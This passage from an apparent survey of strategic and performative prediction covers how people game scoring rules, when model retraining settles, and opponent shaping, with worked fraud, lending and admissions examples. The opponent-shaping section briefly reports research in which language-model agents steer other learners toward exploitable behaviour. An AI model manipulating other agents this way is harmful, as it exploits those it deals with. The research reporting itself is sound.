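The rule must also have no other way of affecting the outcome, which is hard for a lender to ensure. A new rule may change who gets a loan or what interest they pay, and either can affect the default rate even if nobody's savings change. Randomly assigning the rule doesn't solve this, because the loan terms are assigned along with it. The method is more credible when the score has little effect on how applicants are later treated, or when the lender can hold loan terms constant. Horowitz and Rosenfeld note that the approach applies to regression, where the outcome is a number, and not to classification.

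### Inferring costs from before and after

A bank that can't randomize rewards may still have data from before and after it launched a rule. *Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction* (Bracale, Somerstep and colleagues, 2025) estimates people's costs from such data without following individuals over time.

With one feature, the method matches people by rank. Suppose three people have values of 10, 20 and 30 before launch, and a different sample of three has values of 14, 24 and 34 afterwards. Matching the two samples in order from lowest to highest suggests that everyone moved by 4. If the rule rewards each unit with $2, then β = 2, so β/c = 4 gives c = 0.5. With several features there is no single ranking, so the method uses optimal transport, a technique for matching one distribution to another.

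The estimate depends on the strong assumptions that everyone has the same cost function and responds optimally, and that the bank knows what people gain from each possible change. The method also treats every difference between the two periods as a reaction to the rule. If a holiday raised the values by 4, the method would still give c = 0.5, so the bank should first test whether its rule caused the change.

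Bracale and colleagues also note that an arbitrary cost function can't be estimated from a few launches, since each launch shows only one choice for each type of person. They therefore assume a family of cost functions that includes the quadratic one. In tests on real credit data with simulated reactions, assuming the wrong benefit led to wrong cost estimates, but the two errors offset each other, so the predictions of how people would move were still good. The predictions got worse for rules further from the one that produced the data.

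The method needs more data as the number of features grows. The guaranteed bound on its average squared error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/d), where n is the sample size and d the number of features. Halving the bound takes four times as much data with four features and 32 times as much with ten.

### Eligibility that people can manipulate

Some rules decide who gets a treatment rather than predict an outcome. In *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility*, Bong (2026) considers a program that helps some people and harms others, such as subsidized credit-building. The agency running it scores applicants by expected benefit and would like to admit everyone with a score above zero. Applicants can game their scores upward without changing how much they would benefit.

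Suppose getting in is worth 1 to every applicant and raising a score by d costs λd²/2. Applicants will do so if the cost is at most 1, which means they can profitably raise their scores by up to

ρ = √(2/λ)

With λ = 8, ρ is 0.5. If the agency sets the cutoff at 0, everyone with a true score above −0.5 gets in, including people the program would harm. If it sets the cutoff at 0.5, exactly the people with true scores above 0 get in. The agency can therefore correct for gaming completely, although some of the people it wants to admit now have to manipulate their scores to qualify. Bong's measure of welfare doesn't count the burden this puts on them.

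When some groups can raise their scores more easily than others, no single cutoff works for everyone. Bong simulated three groups that could raise their scores by 0.90, 0.70 and 0.35.

| Cutoff | Share of the possible benefit achieved |
|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 55% |
| 0.77 (highest total benefit) | 96% |
| 0.90 (excludes everyone the program would harm) | 95% |
| A separate cutoff for each group | Nearly 100% |

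The cutoff of 0.90 excludes members of the third group whose true scores are between 0 and 0.55, because they can't raise their scores far enough. A separate cutoff for each group avoids this, but it may be illegal for an agency to treat groups differently.

The agency can learn about ρ by observing who gets in. If applicants who needed to gain 0.4 points got in and those who needed 0.6 did not, ρ is between 0.4 and 0.6. But this range applies only to the scoring formula in use at the time. A new formula that put more weight on an easily changed feature would let applicants gain more points for the same effort, so the old range could be too low. If applicants differ in how much they value getting in, no single ρ will fit the data.

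### Counterfactual rules from measured responses

In 2023, economists Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf proposed a way to predict the effects of a new policy rule without estimating anyone's costs or preferences. It requires measurements of how people responded, under the old rule, to surprise policy changes that took effect immediately and to announcements of future changes. Researchers find the combination of these changes that would make policy follow the new rule, then add up their measured effects.

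Suppose a wave of fraud would raise the bank's losses by $10,000 this month and $6,000 next month if it kept its checks as they are. From past changes made at random, the bank knows the following:

- Making checks one unit stricter this month, without notice, cuts this month's losses by $2,000 and has no effect on next month's.
- Announcing now that checks will be one unit stricter next month raises this month's losses by $1,000, because fraudsters bring their attempts forward, and cuts next month's by $3,000.

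The bank wants to know what would happen under a standing rule that tightens checks by half a unit for every $1,000 of extra losses. Let s₁ and s₂ be the extra strictness this month and next. In thousands of dollars, the extra losses are

this month: 10 − 2s₁ + s₂
next month: 6 − 3s₂

The rule requires s₁ to be half the first figure and s₂ half the second. Solving the two equations gives s₁ = 2.8 and s₂ = 1.2, so the extra losses are $5,600 this month and $2,400 next month.

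If the bank had measured only unannounced changes, it would have predicted losses of $5,000 and $3,000. Those predictions assume that next month's stricter checks would be a surprise, but fraudsters who know the rule would expect them. The announcements let the bank measure how fraudsters react to changes they expect, which is how the method addresses Lucas's objection.

The method assumes that responses are linear. An increase of 2.8 units must have 2.8 times the effect of an increase of one unit, and tightening and loosening by the same amount must have opposite effects of the same size. The assumption is most plausible for a new rule that keeps policy within the range of past experience.

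It also assumes that people care about a rule only because of the policy they expect it to produce, so they respond to an expected increase in strictness in the same way whether it comes from a one-time announcement or a new standing rule. That fails if people don't understand or believe the new rule, or if the rule changes what they can infer from the bank's actions. For example, if the bank currently tightens checks only when it has detected a gang, the gang can infer from stricter checks that it has been detected, and leave. The gang couldn't infer this under a rule that tightened checks on a fixed schedule.

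A complete answer requires measured responses to announcements about every future period, but researchers usually have these for only a few. McKay and Wolf therefore also look for the combination of available changes that comes closest to the new rule. The bank could collect its own measurements by announcing small random changes in the probability that it blocks a marked payment. But if these changes never exceeded a few percentage points, predicting the effect of blocking every marked payment would still require assuming that the response grows in proportion to the change.

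## Re-estimating repeatedly while others adapt

An operator can launch a rule, let people react, and fit a new model to the resulting data instead of predicting their reactions in advance. Many companies already retrain their models on a schedule. But the new model gives people a reason to change their behavior again, so the new data can also go out of date. Sometimes a few rounds are enough. In other cases, each round makes the estimates worse, or the process settles on a rule that isn't the best one.

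### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in the original *Performative Prediction* paper, worked out when retraining settles. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The *distribution map* D gives, for each θ, the distribution of data D(θ) that results once the model is in use and people have reacted to it. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a data point z, and the *performative risk* is the average loss after the reaction:

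PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ)

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model does better on the data this one produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model.

Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that stability is much easier to check than optimality. The operator collects data under the current model, retrains, and sees whether the model changes. To check optimality, the operator would have to know how people would react to every other model.

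### When retraining settles

Suppose a shop forecasts that a product's weekly sales will be θ units above their usual level, and gives the product more shelf space when θ is high. Sales then average 10 + 0.5θ units above the usual level. If the shop replaces its forecast each week with the latest average, a forecast that starts at 0 rises to 10, 15, 17.5 and so on, approaching 20, where the forecast equals average sales.

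Now suppose a bank forecasts its weekly fraud losses, in thousands of dollars above or below their usual level, and adds checks in proportion to the forecast, θ. Fraudsters react strongly, so losses average 10 − 1.2θ. A forecast of about 4.5 would come true, but retraining never reaches it. Starting from 0, the forecast goes to 10, −2, 12.4 and −4.88, and the swings keep growing. A high forecast leads to more checks and lower losses, so the next forecast is low, which leads to fewer checks and higher losses.

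Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. Changing θ by one unit moves the distribution by at most ε, measured by how far the data points have to travel on average.
- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point. The slope of the loss rises by at least γ for each unit that θ increases.
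- β limits how much the data can affect that slope. Moving a data point by one unit changes the slope by at most β.

With the squared loss (z − θ)²/2, both γ and β are 1, so the condition is ε < 1. Sensitivity doesn't depend on direction, so ε is 0.5 for the shop and 1.2 for the bank.

The proof compares two models, θ and φ, that are a distance d apart. Let G(θ) be the model that results from retraining on the data θ produces.

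1. Replacing θ with φ moves the data by at most εd.
2. This changes the slope of the average loss, at any given point, by at most βεd.
3. On the old data the slope at G(θ) was zero, so on the new data it is at most βεd. The slope changes by at least γ per unit of distance, so the new minimum, G(φ), is at most βεd/γ from G(θ).
4. If βε/γ is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together. In particular, it moves every model closer to the stable one, by at least that factor each time.

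In the shop's case the factor is 0.5, and the forecast's distance from 20 falls from 20 to 10, 5 and 2.5.

The condition guarantees that retraining will settle, but retraining can also settle without it. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) simulated loan applicants who reacted to a scoring model. Its version of the condition guaranteed that retraining would settle only for reaction strengths below about 0.00000001. On data based on Taiwanese credit card clients, retraining settled within a few rounds at every strength tested. On partly synthetic loan data, it settled for weak reactions but did not settle at strengths of 5, 10 and 15. An operator who can't verify the condition can therefore infer little from that about whether retraining will settle, and has to watch whether successive models are getting closer together.

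### Reactions that jump at a cutoff

The condition also requires small changes in the model to have small effects, which fails when the operator acts on a cutoff. Suppose a school predicts the probability θ that its students will drop out and helps them if θ is above one half. Assume for simplicity that students drop out exactly when they get no help. Then no prediction is stable. If the school predicts 0, nobody gets help and everyone drops out, so retraining raises the prediction to 1. Everyone then gets help and nobody drops out, so retraining lowers the prediction back to 0.

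Retraining on all the data so far, rather than just the latest year's, dampens these swings. The school's predictions go 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and so on, approaching one half. The same change stops the bank's forecasts from swinging ever more widely, and they go 0, 10, 4, 4.4 and 4.48.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove a general result of this kind for *no-regret* algorithms, whose average loss over many rounds ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. Choosing at random among the models such an algorithm has produced is stable on average, however people react. Randomizing also avoids the need to find a single stable model. When reactions are too strong for the condition above, finding one is in general as hard as a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method.

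However, the school's real aim is to keep students in school, not to make stable or accurate predictions. With predictions near one half, it helps its students about every other year. Predicting 1 every year would always be wrong but would keep every student in school.

### Stable but not best

Suppose a video site sets a promotion level θ for one type of video and earns a profit of θz − θ²/2, where z is viewers' interest. Promotion raises interest, which averages 10 + 0.25θ. Each time the site retrains, it treats the interest in its latest data as fixed, so it sets θ equal to the average interest. Repeated retraining settles where θ = 10 + 0.25θ, at about 13.3, for an average profit of about 88.9. But the average profit after viewers react is 10θ − 0.25θ², which reaches its maximum of 100 at θ = 20.

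Retraining misses the better rule because it evaluates every option on the current audience. With interest at 13.3, raising θ to 20 would cut profit to 66.7 if interest stayed there. But the change would also raise interest to 15, which adds 33.3 to profit. Retraining involves only what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call *learning*, which is optimizing for the current audience, and does not account for *steering*, which is raising profit by changing the audience.

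Retraining with the squared loss would produce exactly the same sequence of models, because (z − θ)²/2 is the site's loss plus z²/2, and retraining treats z²/2 as a constant. Under the squared loss, 13.3 would also be optimal, as long as promotion changes only the average interest and not how much it varies. The site therefore can't tell from the sequence of retrained models whether a better rule exists.

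Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal models lie at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. The gap is therefore small when the reaction is weak. If the site can choose θ between 0 and 20, L is 20 and the bound is 10, while the actual gap is 6.7.

An operator shouldn't always want the optimal model. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, a lender's predictions affect interest rates and so affect defaults. For one group, the model predicts a default rate of 0.5 + θ, and the actual rate is 0.7 + 0.2θ. A second group is the mirror image. The stable model has θ = 0.25 and correctly predicts that 75% of the first group will default. The optimal model has θ = 0.33 and predicts 83%, but 77% default. Its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 instead of 0.188) because outcomes are easier to predict when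 they are further from 50–50. By this measure, the lender does better if it exaggerates the first group's risk and pushes more of its members into default.

### Using only causal features

One way to limit the reaction is to predict an outcome only from its causes. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) gives the example of a car insurer whose model uses a car's safety features and its color, both correlated with claims. Installing safety features is an improvement, while picking a different color is gaming the model.

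Suppose the outcome is a fixed function of its causes plus independent noise. A model that has learned this function has an average squared error equal to the variance of the noise, however drivers change their features. Retraining on the same features finds the same function, so the model is stable however strongly drivers react. This requires a model flexible enough to represent the function and data that cover the features drivers move to. The insurer must also keep color out of the model, because a model retrained with access to color will use it whenever it happens to predict claims.

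This approach fails in fraud detection because the bank can observe almost nothing that causes a payment to be fraudulent. The marker and most other useful signals are effects of fraud, so a model restricted to causes could not use them.

Kühne and colleagues therefore study a larger set of features, the *stable blanket*, which adds effects of the outcome that people can't manipulate, directly or indirectly, and the other causes of those effects. For the bank, one such effect might be that the real cardholder's phone is in another city. They prove that the stable blanket does at least as well as the causes alone when people want the model to be as wrong as possible, or when they want a better score and weigh it against what it takes to get one. When people have other aims, the causes alone can do better.

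Even the stable blanket can discard too much. In one of the paper's examples, people can influence a signal but can corrupt it only with probability p. If p is 10%, a model that uses the signal has an average squared error of at most 0.09. The stable blanket is empty, so a model limited to it guesses 50% every time and has an error of 0.25. Similarly, after fraudsters have adapted, the marker still catches 20 frauds a week.

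Excluding a feature because people manipulate it can have drawbacks, as US credit scoring shows. Scoring models traditionally counted accounts on which an applicant was only an authorized user. Companies began charging $1,000 to $2,000 to add applicants to a stranger's well-kept account. According to research that Kühne and colleagues cite, adding one such account moved 28% of subprime borrowers into a better credit category without changing how they repaid. The score developer FICO announced in 2007 that its next model would ignore authorized-user accounts. This would have left overall accuracy about the same but made scores less accurate for people with two or fewer accounts of their own. After warnings that ignoring the accounts might also break a rule protecting spouses who share accounts, FICO gave authorized-user accounts less weight instead.

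Hidden factors limit causal models in another way. Suppose applicants who earn over $60,000 always repay a loan, those who earn under $40,000 never do, and whether those in between repay depends on something the lender can't see. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde et al., 2026) shows that a strict causal rule can remove this uncertainty. If the lender requires $60,000 and every applicant is willing and able to raise their income by $20,000, everyone in the middle group does so and then repays. The rule makes no errors, even if applicants can raise their incomes by more. But if they can raise them by only $10,000, the rule rejects some people who earn $45,000 and would have repaid.

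Genuine improvement does not make retraining easier either. Avasarala and colleagues study *recourse*, advice to people with a poor score on what to change. Their condition for retraining to settle is stricter when changing one feature also changes others and the outcome, because the data then shift more. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) points out that recourse can also undermine itself. If a lender advises applicants to open a savings account and many do, having one may stop predicting repayment, and the retrained model may reject the people who followed the advice.

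### When the others learn too

The distribution map assumes that people react to a model in the same way every time it is deployed. Fraudsters who drop the marker and never restore it violate this assumption, because the bank's original rule no longer produces the data it once did. While people are still learning, an estimate describes only how they reacted when the bank collected the data.

Retraining by other organizations can also keep a forecast from settling when it otherwise would. Suppose two banks face the same fraudsters, and each bank's losses average 10 − 0.7θ₁ − 0.7θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two banks' forecasts. If only one bank retrains, its forecast settles. If both retrain, starting from 0, their forecasts go to 10, −4, 15.6 and −11.84. A bank that tested its retraining schedule while its rival's forecast stayed fixed would wrongly conclude that the schedule was safe. Farina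 and Perdomo extend their result about random choice among past models to several learners, and to settings where people's reactions depend on earlier models.

Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, model lenders and borrowers as two populations in which successful strategies spread. Lenders set a low, medium or high bar, and unqualified borrowers either improve or fake their applications. Faster retraining could lead to a state in which faking prevails. When strict lenders also offered recourse, the populations cycled: lenders relaxed their standards, faking increased, lenders tightened their standards again, and borrowers turned to real improvement. These results are theoretical and include no measurements of real lenders, but they are a reason not to assume that more frequent updates are safer.

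#### Opponent shaping

An AI system can also account for how its actions affect what others learn. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced a method for this in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018), and researchers now call the approach *opponent shaping*. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy x to improve its payoff V(x, y), treating the other agent's policy y as fixed. A shaping learner instead adjusts x to improve V(x, y + Δy), where Δy is the other agent's next learning step, which depends on x.

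In the fraud example, x is the probability π of blocking a marked payment and y is the share m of fraud that carries the marker. The bank stops 100πm frauds a week. As in the earlier example of random blocking, an ordinary learner ends up always blocking, which stops 20. Suppose fraudsters move a fraction α of the way toward their preferred share, 0.8 − 0.6π, in each round. A learner that allows for their next step settles at

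π = 1.33/(1 + α)

or at 1 if this is larger. If fraudsters adjust fully in one round (α = 1), π is two-thirds and the bank stops 26.7 frauds a week, the most it can. If they go halfway, π is 0.89 and the bank stops 23.7. If they go less than a third of the way, the bank blocks everything, just like the ordinary learner. Looking one step ahead misses most of a slow reaction.

Foerster and colleagues tested the method on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Ordinary learners learned to defect, while pairs of shaping learners mostly learned to cooperate and to punish defection. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) presents a method that accounts for the other agent's whole course of learning without needing its learning equations. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that language models can steer other learners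 toward cooperation in some simple games and toward exploitable behavior in others.

These methods require practicing many times against the same kind of opponent, which a bank can't do with real fraudsters. Other agents can also shape the bank's behavior, just as the buyer refused a price of $8 to teach the seller to charge $4.

#### Competition for limited places

If an operator can accept only a fixed number of people, one applicant's reaction changes what the others need to do to get in. Roshni Sahoo and Stefan Wager analyze this in *Policy Learning with Competing Agents* (2022). Suppose a college has places for 20% of its applicants, whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so the cutoff is 80. Half of the applicants then learn to raise their scores by 10 points. If the cutoff stayed at 80, 30% of them and 20% of the others would get in, which is more than the college has room for.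 The cutoff therefore rises to 85, and the college admits 25% of those who learned to raise their scores and 15% of the others.

Sahoo and Wager assume that applicants respond to the previous round's rule. They show that with many applicants, and enough randomness in the scores, the cutoff settles close to an equilibrium value. A small change in the rule then has a direct effect, with the cutoff held fixed, and an effect through the cutoff. The operator can estimate both by varying the rule slightly from one applicant to the next, much as Wager and Xu varied freelancers' pay. Sahoo and Wager tried this on data from a US education survey with simulated reactions. An operator who re-estimated only the direct effect would keep changing the rule without accounting for the applicants it displaces.

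### The case against treating the world as fixed

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that mainstream AI research builds this kind of mistake into its methods. Developers train models on fixed data and score them on fixed tests, neither of which reacts to the model. Reinforcement learning usually treats the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′ as independent of the system's policy π. After deployment, people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to the policy, so the probability becomes P_π(s′ | s, a). The paper calls optimization in this setting *self-undermining*, because the harder a system exploits a pattern in past data, the faster others adapt and destroy it.

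The fall from 80 frauds stopped to 20 fits this description, and the criticism of fixed tests is sound. But other agents' reactions can also increase a system's effect. At German gas stations, pricing software raised margins only once competitors had adopted it too. Lucas's temporary tax credit also worked better because firms reacted to it.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that developers can't rely on predicting other people's reactions, because a large deployment creates situations with no precedent, people react to the predictions themselves, and there are too many agents to model. They add that even an accurate prediction wouldn't give a system the right to settle matters that people should be able to contest.

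The objection about precedent is strong for a national launch, as Kenya's teachers' union showed. The other two practical objections are overstated. A forecast can account for people's reactions to it and still come true. Björkegren and colleagues predicted which disclosed rules would do better without modeling how participants affected one another. The argument about rights is separate because it concerns what a system is allowed to do, not whether its estimates are correct.

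Trivedi and colleagues propose testing AI systems against opponents that adapt. This would catch failures that a fixed test misses, but the score would depend on how closely the opponents resembled real people. They acknowledge that no existing test meets all their requirements.

### Retraining often, standing still or moving slowly

In the earlier shop and bank examples, the error depends on how the operator updates. Both start with a forecast of 0, which is wrong by 10. The table gives the gap between the forecast and the actual average after four updates.

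| Way of updating | Shop (10 + 0.5θ) | Bank (10 − 1.2θ) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain fully on the latest data | 0.6 | 20.7 |
| Retrain on all data so far | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| Move a quarter of the way to the latest average | 5.9 | 0.4 |
| Keep the original forecast | 10 | 10 |

Full retraining works best when the reaction is mild and reinforces the forecast, and worst when the reaction is strong and opposes it. It also responds fastest to outside changes, such as a new payment app, but it follows random variation too. The retraining schedule can also fail to match how quickly people react. If fraudsters take four weeks to notice a new rule, a bank that retrains every week fits each model to their reaction to an older model.

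Small steps are safer when nobody knows how strong the reaction is. Avasarala and colleagues found that on the loan data where full retraining failed, small steps kept bringing successive models closer together, although some runs had not finished after 1,000 steps. However, small steps leave the forecast wrong for longer after a sudden change. If they only follow the latest data, they also lead to the stable rule rather than the best one. For the video site, they would end at 13.3, as full retraining does. To reach 20, the site would have to measure how interest changes with each step.

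A fixed rule's error doesn't shrink, but the rule gives other people time to finish adapting, so the operator can measure their full reaction. A fixed rule can also be the best choice if the operator accounts for that reaction when picking it, using a response model like the one from Kenya. The bank would have no error if it committed to a forecast of 4.5. But if fraudsters found a new method, that forecast would become wrong, and a bank that never updated would keep using it.

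A compromise is to discard the data from the adjustment period, as in a switchback experiment. If fraudsters need four weeks to adapt, the bank could change its rule every eight weeks and retrain on the last four weeks of each period. It would then update the rule six or seven times a year instead of 52.
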